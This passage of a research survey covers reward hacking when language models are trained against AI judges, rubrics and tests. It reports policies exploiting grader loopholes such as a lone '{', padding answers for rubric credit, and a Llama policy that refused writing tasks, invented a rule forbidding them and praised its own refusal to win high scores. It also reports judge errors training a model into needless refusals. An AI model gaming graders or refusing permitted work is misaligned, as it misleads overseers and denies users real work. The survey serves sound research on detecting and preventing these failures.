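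GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel may be the one that is wrong. The comparison with the experts also used answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against these judges, so the panel could be less accurate on answers from a policy late in training.

### Which flaws a policy finds first

Wang and colleagues tested planted biases one at a time. One AI judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the score if the answer had a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task, using four such features. The table gives the training step at which the model began to exploit each bias.

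| Planted bias | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kind closing phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| A fixed format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Every feature earned the same bonus, so the size of the reward can't explain the order. But the features differed in how they related to good work early in training. In the first 60 steps, the odds of containing self-praise were only about half as high for good answers as for poor ones. For the words and closing phrases, the odds were about equal. Rewarding good answers would therefore have discouraged self-praise at first, and the policy took longer to learn that self-praise earned the bonus. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs.

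The policy discovered the grader's planted bias toward self-praise late in training, but this bias did the most harm. The policy's final HealthBench score was 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that AI judges already have. Some judges that compare a mathematics answer with the correct one will accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers predicted that a policy would first exploit the trick with the highest *exposure*, the number of rewards it earns per step at the start of training:

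exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × share of those the judge accepts

A trick's exposure is the rate at which the policy tries it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that the policy tries in 4% of answers and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A trick that the policy tries in 1% of answers and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about two. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited a trick, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

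The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, one was 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate judge in only one run. A developer therefore has to check samples of the policy's output as well as test the judge.

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the policy exploited the grader only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group and so GRPO gives it a large advantage. But they first had to teach the policy the tricks, because it had produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Their method predicts which flaw a policy will find first, but the experiment doesn't show how soon a policy would find one without being taught.

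### What the rubric leaves out

In all these cases, the judge gave credit that an answer hadn't earned. But even when the judge applies every criterion correctly, a policy's score can rise while its answers get worse in ways no criterion covers. For example, even a perfect judge would have given full marks to the answer that advised mixing bicarbonate with calcium.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this second failure in the medical model they had trained against the strong judge. The panel of three models compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

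| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy learned to include more in its answers, and their average length grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the weight in the training rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors and other faults, which are harder to foresee, as the trouble with pitfall criteria showed.

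However, the instructions for judging without the rubric would have pushed the judges towards the untrained model's shorter answers. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is sensible for medical advice. No physicians checked the judges' scores.

A stronger judge can fix misreadings of the rubric, but it can't deduct marks for a fault that no criterion mentions. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, probably because fewer empty additions earned credit. Fixing the rest of the drop requires a better rubric or a judge that assesses the whole answer.

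*Chasing the Tail* (2025) refined rubrics with pairs of excellent and varied answers, so that the criteria were more accurate for work near the top of the scale. Over-optimisation on health and finance questions still happened with these rubrics, but it began much later.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues suspected that policies exploit rubrics partly because the same criteria earn rewards at every step. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, randomly removes some of the criteria before each reward is calculated, using the same selection for every draft in a group. A stock template that satisfies "well organized" then earns nothing extra on steps when that criterion is missing. The table gives reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, and "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

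| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but hardly changed the best score. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than dropout produced late in training. *RubricArmor* also points out that the method does not fix faults in the rubric. On HealthBench-Hard, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

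The gains on HealthBench-Hard may be noise, because the researchers ran almost every setting only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with half of the criteria dropped. Its two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The reported 3-point gain comes from the first run, and the second shows no gain. The 6- and 7-point gains on ResearchQA are more convincing because they are larger than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs.

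A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% when they are dropped as a block. Yang and colleagues report that this raised the late averages by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. But in the one setting they repeated, the first Block Dropout run scored 25.1%, below the 26.2% of the first run with ordinary dropout.

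### Better judges and more of them

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which also supplied the reference score. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, every policy trained against them was badly over-optimised by the end of training. Larger judges generally delayed this and allowed a higher peak in the reference score. Neither rubrics nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

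Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring kept improving in the reference score. The judges' agreement with the reference on fixed answers would not have predicted this. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet policies trained against the smaller judge got higher reference scores.

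Another remedy is to average the verdicts of several judges, which cancels only the errors that the judges don't share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average verdict of four models. The reward still rose while accuracy fell, because the trained model found faulty lines of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

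Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced a shared error. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with an AI judge deciding which answers were right. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training against a strict judge, it refused to name 98% of them. It still knew most of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

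The cause was a small number of grading errors. Among the 750 training questions, the model had correctly answered only 12 about the capitals of former states, and the judge had rejected 11 of those answers. A majority vote of five judges didn't help much, because the judges rejected the same answers. The two models trained against that vote declined to answer 85% and 95% of the former-state questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall rate of "I don't know" revealed the problem.

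By contrast, when a lenient judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model mostly learned that answer for that question only. Errors spread when they apply to a whole kind of question. An AI judge slightly biased against one genre of story could plausibly train a model to avoid the whole genre in the same way, with no answer key to reveal the error.

Showing the judge a few correct answers worked better than adding more judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the correct answer to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw the answer to 1%. Nobody has shown that a small share of expert verdicts would do the same for work that has no correct answer.

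### Stopping early

Developers can avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but the training judge's score doesn't help them identify it. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or very near the end.

One proposed signal of whether a policy is still improving comes from the policy itself. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less probability it assigns to the same answers when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. When it stops shrinking, the policy has probably stopped improving. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

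The new signal's measured benefit was small. Across three sizes of policy trained against the weak medical judge, the version with the highest training score had a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, while the version chosen by the new signal was at most 0.13% below. Choosing the right version would have mattered far more in the ResearchQA run, where the reference score fell by about a third.

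Stopping early also doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's rubric score and the new signal both peaked near the end. Developers following either one would have kept training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

Developers can also look for exploitation in the training logs. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late answers and tries to identify when a trick became established. On six runs in which the policy had exploited a planted bias, the agent's best version was off by 20 steps on average. Because every run contained exploitation, the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

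### Updating the judge during training

Gao and colleagues' calculation suggested that retraining the judge in rounds should help, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the judge along with the policy. *EvoRS* (2026) adds that a useful judge must distinguish between the current policy's answers to the same question, which accuracy on older answers doesn't guarantee.

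*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes one way to reduce reward hacking. A separate language model reads the policy's recent answers, looks for new tricks and writes a criterion against each one. The judge uses these criteria to penalize the tricks in later batches.

Two experiments suggest that repairs of this kind may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that blocked one trick, and each time the policy exploited a different one. Liu and colleagues rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to target a trick they had already found, but the model still failed to detect it. The survey also warns that a policy and its judge can settle into a less visible form of reward hacking. Fresh human verdicts would be a safer source of corrections because they don't depend on an AI model detecting the trick.

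### When the reference is fooled too

The policies that had seemed to do best used a trick that GPT-OSS-120B failed to recognize. When Liu and colleagues read the answers that had earned the rising reference scores, they found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it refused, made up a rule that forbade such essays, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. They inspected more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

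The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Although a person would have noticed at once that the small Llama policy had written no essay, it scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The main weakness of the evidence on open-ended work is that the reference score usually comes from another AI model. The study misses reward hacking if the policy also fools the reference model, as it did here, and exaggerates reward hacking if the reference model penalizes a harmless change in style. Using a panel of models from three companies reduces the risk, but the models may share blind spots, as Yue and Vance's judges did.

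The experiments on mathematics and factual questions don't have this weakness, because they checked outputs against known answers. They leave little doubt that models can gain reward while their work gets worse, but they can't show how large the effect is for medical advice or stories.

Experts could test this directly by comparing answers from the middle and the end of a training run without knowing which were which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error would be about five points. At the pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, they would take about 13 hours of expert time.

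## Training on creative writing and other work without an answer key

AI judges measure most reported gains in creative writing, and their preferences don't always match readers'. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid fiction readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They preferred the human translations, while every automatic measure, including AI judges, scored the AI translations higher. Only two readers judged each book, but the result is a reason to check whether people or AI judges did the comparing when a paper reports that training improved a model's stories.

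People and AI judges sometimes agree. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), non-expert readers and AI judges both preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's, though the readers called ties more often. By majority verdict on each pair, the readers preferred the trained model's answer 50.7% of the time and the untrained model's 8.7% of the time. For the four AI judges, the figures were 63.3% and 13.3%.

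### A model that compares its own drafts

Rubric Curriculum RL, which Motwani and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, has a larger human comparison behind it. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to write short fiction without using human preferences or a stronger teacher model. The method works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the untrained model serves as the judge.
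2. The policy writes eight stories for the same prompt.
3. The judge compares every two stories on a single criterion, such as the coherence of the plot, and a story's reward is its win rate.
4. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest one carries half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

Suppose that at step 250 the criteria are plot, characters and dialogue, with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. One story wins 6 of its 7 comparisons on plot, 5 on characters and 2 on dialogue, so its reward is 0.54. Another wins 3, 3 and 6, so its reward is 0.64. The second story gets more reinforcement, although it is weaker on the two older criteria, plot and characters, because the policy is meant to learn dialogue at this stage.

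The researchers chose the 100-step interval based on a separate test in which they trained models on one criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion rose throughout, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the training target before further training on the old one makes the stories much worse.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained models, in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on about 38% of the pairs. The trained model's stories therefore seem to differ from the untrained model's in ways that all three annotators could see.

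AI judges gave similar verdicts. On FictionBench, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 73.9% of the time. On a second benchmark, the figure was 69.3% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 65.4% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% with Claude Opus 4.5.

The evidence on long training comes only from an AI judge, GPT-5.2. In its comparisons, the policy was still improving after 1,000 steps and beat the base model about 75% of the time by step 1,300. A baseline trained by scoring each story against a fixed rubric leveled off at 55–65% within a few hundred steps. People never compared the two trained models with each other, or an early version of the policy with a late one.

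The human result is also modest, because the opponent was the same 4B model before training. GPT-5.2 still preferred stories from the untrained 8B model in 60% of comparisons with the trained 4B model, and stories from the untrained 14B model in 72%. All of these models are very small by current standards, so the experiment shows that a weak model can improve its writing by using its own judgment, but it didn't test a strong one. Encouragingly, the AI-judged gains grew with model size, from a 54.6% win rate over the base model at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

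The researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately. The table gives win rates against the base model on FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Each story scored separately | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Stories compared in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

By this measure, most of the improvement came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. On HealthBench, comparisons added only about one point to the gain from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of criterion. They argue that a judge can decide fairly reliably whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but has more trouble scoring a plot out of context.

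The order of the criteria may matter too. Three random orders all did well on FictionBench, but on the second benchmark their win rates against the untrained model were 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%.

High scores from an AI evaluator are weaker evidence than any of these comparisons. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B model with a separate rubric for each request. An AI evaluator scored the model at 0.863 for general writing, just above the far larger Kimi K2 at 0.859. I doubt many readers would rank the smaller model higher.

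### Ranked reference answers

Win rates among a policy's own drafts can't show whether the stories are getting better. *Tournament Style RL*, also from ICML 2026, solves this problem with a fixed set of opponents. Before training, the researchers collect and rank reference answers that range from poor to good. During training, an AI judge compares each draft with every reference, and the draft's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With ten references, a draft that beats six gets 0.6, and a single mistaken verdict changes the reward by only 0.1. If the average reward later rises to 0.8, the policy has improved by the judge's standard.

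The researchers tested the method on four subjective tasks with two models and report that it clearly outperformed existing methods. People also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

With a fixed set of references, though, the training signal disappears once a policy beats all ten, because every draft then gets a reward of 1. Developers could add stronger references, but the new rewards would not be comparable with the old ones. A trick that exploits a flaw in the judge would also work against every reference, and the rising reward would look like progress.

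### A discriminator trained on human stories

Human writing can supply a training signal even when nobody has rated it. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a *discriminator*, a second model that learns to distinguish human stories from those written by the policy (the story-writing model). An AI judge first compares the policy's story with a human one written for the same prompt. The policy's story gets no reward if it loses, but if it wins, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it.

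The researchers keep retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest stories, so it learns which features the policy overuses. For stories with a given feature, an ideal discriminator's probability would be

D = h / (h + m)

where h is the share of human stories with the feature and m is the share of the policy's stories with it. Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone but 50% of the policy's do. If tone is all that the discriminator considers, a winning ominous story earns 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other winning story earns 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. The policy then has a strong reason to write fewer ominous stories. When its share falls to 10%, both rewards are 0.5 and the pressure stops.

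Damani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a popular human story. When they rewarded the model only for winning comparisons judged by an AI, more than half of its stories were ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones. About 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other training methods.

With the discriminator, the stories stayed much closer to the human mix of tones and styles. Their win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, a slightly smaller gain than without the discriminator. GPT-5.5, which took no part in the training, judged these comparisons, and no human readers were involved.

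The discriminator works well only if it is given the right information. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. The researchers therefore gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead.

Resembling human stories isn't enough to make a story good. A model that only learned to imitate the Reddit stories lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops, and its win rate fell.

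### A reward that recognizes expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) took the more direct approach of correcting the judge. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write missing sections of well-written academic papers, at about the length of the originals. The same two models then compared the AI sections with the human ones and preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they used ordinary machine-written rubrics, the AI version scored higher every time.

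A policy that trained against such a judge would learn to write less like the experts. The researchers' method, RL-XAR, therefore starts from the assumption that the expert's version is better:

1. Take a passage by an accomplished writer, together with the text around it.
2. Have a language model write its own version of the passage.
3. Have another model write a rubric from the surrounding text, and score both versions.
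4. Wherever the AI version scores higher, revise the instructions for writing rubrics, and repeat.
5. Train the policy against the resulting rubrics.

On papers held out from this process, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the AI sections. The early rubrics listed everything a section could mention, which favored AI sections that summarized the whole paper. The later rubrics rewarded writers for choosing what to leave out.

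For fiction, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue stories from out-of-copyright books, some by winners of the Pulitzer and Nobel prizes. On a scale where the original continuation scores 10, Qwen's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. The best of the leading models, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. GPT-5.6 scored the continuations with the kind of rubric that Qwen had trained on, which gave Qwen an advantage over the other models.

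The human evidence is a small blind test in which the researchers themselves were the judges. They preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's in 19 of 20 pairs, and its paper section in 16 of 18. These margins are far too large to be chance, but the judges had designed the method and may have recognized the untrained model by its habits, such as weak similes. They didn't compare the trained model's stories with the originals or with a leading model's, so the human test doesn't support the ranking above Claude.

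The rubrics might also detect human writing instead of good writing. To check this, Li and colleagues sorted human papers by writing quality and compared them with GPT-5.6's versions. The best-written human papers led by 1.39 points, the middling ones by 0.95 and the worst by 0.37, so the rubrics for papers track quality to some extent. Li and colleagues didn't run this test on the stories, and rubrics learned from out-of-copyright books might just reward old-fashioned prose.

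A policy can also overfit to these rubrics. After the first round of training on papers, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on a second set of rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training against both sets fixed the drop.

In the story experiment, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. Adding a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words. The AI judge's rubric score was 8.2 with and without the program, so the score did not reflect a large change in the rhythm of the prose.

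The method worked less well on Wikipedia articles. The trained model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues blame this partly on the training judge, which was too weak to detect the difference between the human and AI versions.

### What image-preference models reward

An image-preference model is a reward model that predicts which picture people would choose for a given prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example from an image generator trained against one such model, HPSv3. The prompt asked only for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball, but the generator added a person. The picture looked attractive and still got a high score, despite getting details of the prompt wrong.

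This example fits a broader pattern that *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes, in which scores rise while people find the images worse. This can happen even when the grader agrees well with people on existing images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose a model from the HPS family for its experiments because it agrees closely with human preferences. For fiction, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise treats agreement with people on fixed pairs of human stories as a different measurement from agreement on stories by a model that changes during training.

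People may vote for a picture because it is beautiful, not because it matches the prompt, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a preference model on about 5 million pairs of human votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. The researchers still added separate scores for including what the prompt requested and for leaving out unwanted extras, and a penalty for tricks they had already seen.

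Similar reasoning applies to design. In the talk *Ending AI Slop*, Castello Branco (2026) proposed that developers let programs check whatever a company has already specified, such as its brand colors and typefaces, and leave style to human experts. She also argued that developers should record who made each choice, because a design halfway between two people's tastes may please neither. Both suggestions are sensible, but she founded a company that sells such expert judgments, and she presented no measured results.

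### Blind comparisons with professional authors

The strongest evidence that AI prose can please trained readers comes from a method that uses no grader. In the study described earlier, trained writers and AI models imitated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie in passages of at most 450 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, training it to predict each author's text without any score for quality. Other models had only a prompt.

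The table gives the chance that a reader chose the AI passage over the trained writer's. The figures for fine-tuned models come from the study, and those for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

| | Trained readers, prompted AI | Trained readers, fine-tuned AI | General readers, prompted AI | General readers, fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better writing | 27% | 58% | 57% | 70% |
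| Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% | 51% | 80% |

The odds ratios make the effects sound larger than the percentages do. For example, the 74% corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16, because the study divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds.

After fine-tuning, the AI passages won more than half of the comparisons on writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors, counting both groups of readers. The imitations were no better for authors with more published text. The median cost was $81 per author.

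*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a closely related experiment with 28 trained writers and 131 general readers. The trained writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the AI had only a prompt, but preferred the AI passage 62% of the time after the AI was fine-tuned. The general readers preferred the AI passages in both cases. The two studies share much of their design and probably the same 28 writers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

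Readers in the second study also explained their choices. General readers mostly mentioned clarity, organization and flow, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. Trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. The two groups therefore seem to differ in what they value, not just in how carefully they read.

The choice of readers also affects what a grader learns. A reward model that learned from the general readers' choices would have favored the prompted AI passages, which trained readers rejected nearly three-quarters of the time. The Reddit votes behind LitBench and the votes behind many image-preference models likewise come mostly from the public.

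The fine-tuned models competed with trained writers imitating novelists such as Han Kang and Rushdie, not with the novelists themselves. Readers also can't tell from a 450-word passage whether a plot holds together or a voice becomes tiresome over a whole book. However, the models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better from a prompt alone.

After learning that they had preferred AI passages, many of the trained writers said they were less sure they could recognize good writing. This is a problem for using experts as the reference for an AI judge, because the experts' standards may change as they read more AI prose.

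### Why stories become alike

Fine-tuning on an author's books produces a separate model for each style, but training one model for everyone against a single score tends to push its stories toward one type.

A small difference in reward is enough. When training maximizes reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model, the best possible policy multiplies the original frequency of each kind of story by

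e^(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model uses ten plots equally often. Nine of them always earn a reward of 0.50, and the tenth earns 0.55. With β = 0.01, the strongest penalty that Damani and colleagues tried, the tenth plot becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as common as each of the others. It then accounts for 94% of all stories, even though readers would hardly notice a difference of 0.05. Real training runs usually stop well before this point, but they move toward it.

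The preference data can narrow the range further. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows one family of models through successive stages of training and reports that their fiction becomes less varied. It cites two likely causes: annotators tend to prefer familiar text, and the names, settings and professions that recur in AI stories seem to come from preference data, not the original training text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that pooling people's preferences can also hide minority tastes.

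A judge that reads one story at a time can't detect any of this. Suppose it gives 8 out of 10 to a story about a widow who finds an old letter. A policy that writes a hundred versions of that story averages 8, and so does a policy that writes a hundred different stories of the same quality. Repetition doesn't lower the average reward, because each story is scored separately. Comparing two stories at a time doesn't solve the problem if the judge only picks the better one. Individual readers may not notice either, since each sees only one story about the widow.

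Researchers therefore have to examine many outputs together. They can do this at several levels:

- **Wording.** The share of different words in a text, or the unpredictability of each next word, is easy to calculate. In the experiment by Motwani and colleagues, this unpredictability (the *entropy*) stayed at 93% of its original level with Rubric Curriculum RL but fell to 73% with the fixed rubric.
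- **Meaning.** Software can turn each story into a list of numbers that represents its content and then measure how similar the lists are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* speaks of collapse only when a model's outputs are more alike than those in the target data, which allows for the fact that human stories also resemble each other.
- **Story features.** Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories by 15 features, including genre, tone and pacing, and compared the frequencies with those in human stories. If 50% of a model's stories are ominous and 10% of human ones are, their distance on tone is at least 0.4, where 0 means identical frequencies and 1 means no overlap.

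The 93% for Rubric Curriculum RL is a good result for word choice, but it doesn't show that the plots stayed varied. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites evidence that AI stories with different wording still repeat the same plot elements.

To preserve variety, the reward must reflect the whole set of stories. The discriminator does this indirectly. It reads one story at a time, but it keeps learning from the policy's latest output, so a feature that becomes too common starts to count against every story that has it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) does it directly by making variety within a group of stories the main goal and treating quality as a minimum requirement. Some quality requirement is necessary because incoherent stories can also be very different from each other.

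## Code that passes its tests and is still rejected

In software development, researchers can compare a verifier with expert judgment on the same piece of work. When someone submits a change to an open-source project, tests check how the code behaves, and a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the official version. Maintainers also care whether other people can understand and change the code later, so they sometimes reject a change that passes every test.

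### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR measured how often AI-written code passes its tests and is still rejected. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A model tries to fix each issue, and an automated grader runs tests that came with the original human fix.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They used GitHub, as they normally do, to review 296 changes that GPT-5 and four Claude models had written for 95 issues. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests had rejected good code.

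The maintainers would have merged about a third to a half of the changes that passed the tests, depending on the model. On average across the five models, the share of issues solved was 34.9 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

Some of this gap comes from the maintainers' own strictness. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. This reduces the gap to 24.2 points. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing changes were unfit to merge. The averages suggest a little over 40%, because the models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts and the gap is about 24 points.

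### What the adjustment assumes

Dividing by 68% gives the right answer if maintainers reject 32% of good changes by chance and never accept a bad one. If they also accept 10% of bad changes, a raw merge rate of 34% means that (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the changes were good, instead of 50%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain. It comes from only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way, and a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%.

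The maintainers seem to disagree with the original decisions mostly over finishing touches. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Like other experts, they agree with each other only to a limited extent, so any single verdict is a noisy standard for comparison.

The 68% measures that noise and isn't a fair human score to compare with the models'. The human changes were final versions, and people usually revise their code after a reviewer comments on it, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models lacked the ability to pass review, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But METR also helped the models by deleting debugging files they had left behind and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

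### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Sometimes the change didn't fix the issue, had bugs, or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these faults. In other cases the code worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's standards, which no test of behavior would detect.

The mix of failures changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be broken. Claude Opus 4 satisfied the maintainers only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

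The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, so the 24-point gap is a poor estimate for current models. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study published in August 2025, suggested the same conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the changes and found none that a project could merge as it stood. However, only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable changes about 6% of the time.

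The four passing changes had problems that the tests didn't check for. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting or similar rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change, about a third of the time the original developers took to do such tasks from scratch.

### Tests that reject correct code

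Tests also reject code that works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* omits this kind of error when it says a verifier can fail only by accepting bad output. In 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too.

In the second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use it.

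Some tests required details that were not in the task. For example, a test may require a function to have a particular name, so a model that writes the same function under another name fails. Other tests enforced requirements that nobody could have inferred from the instructions, and some instructions led the model toward the wrong behavior. Some tests also checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

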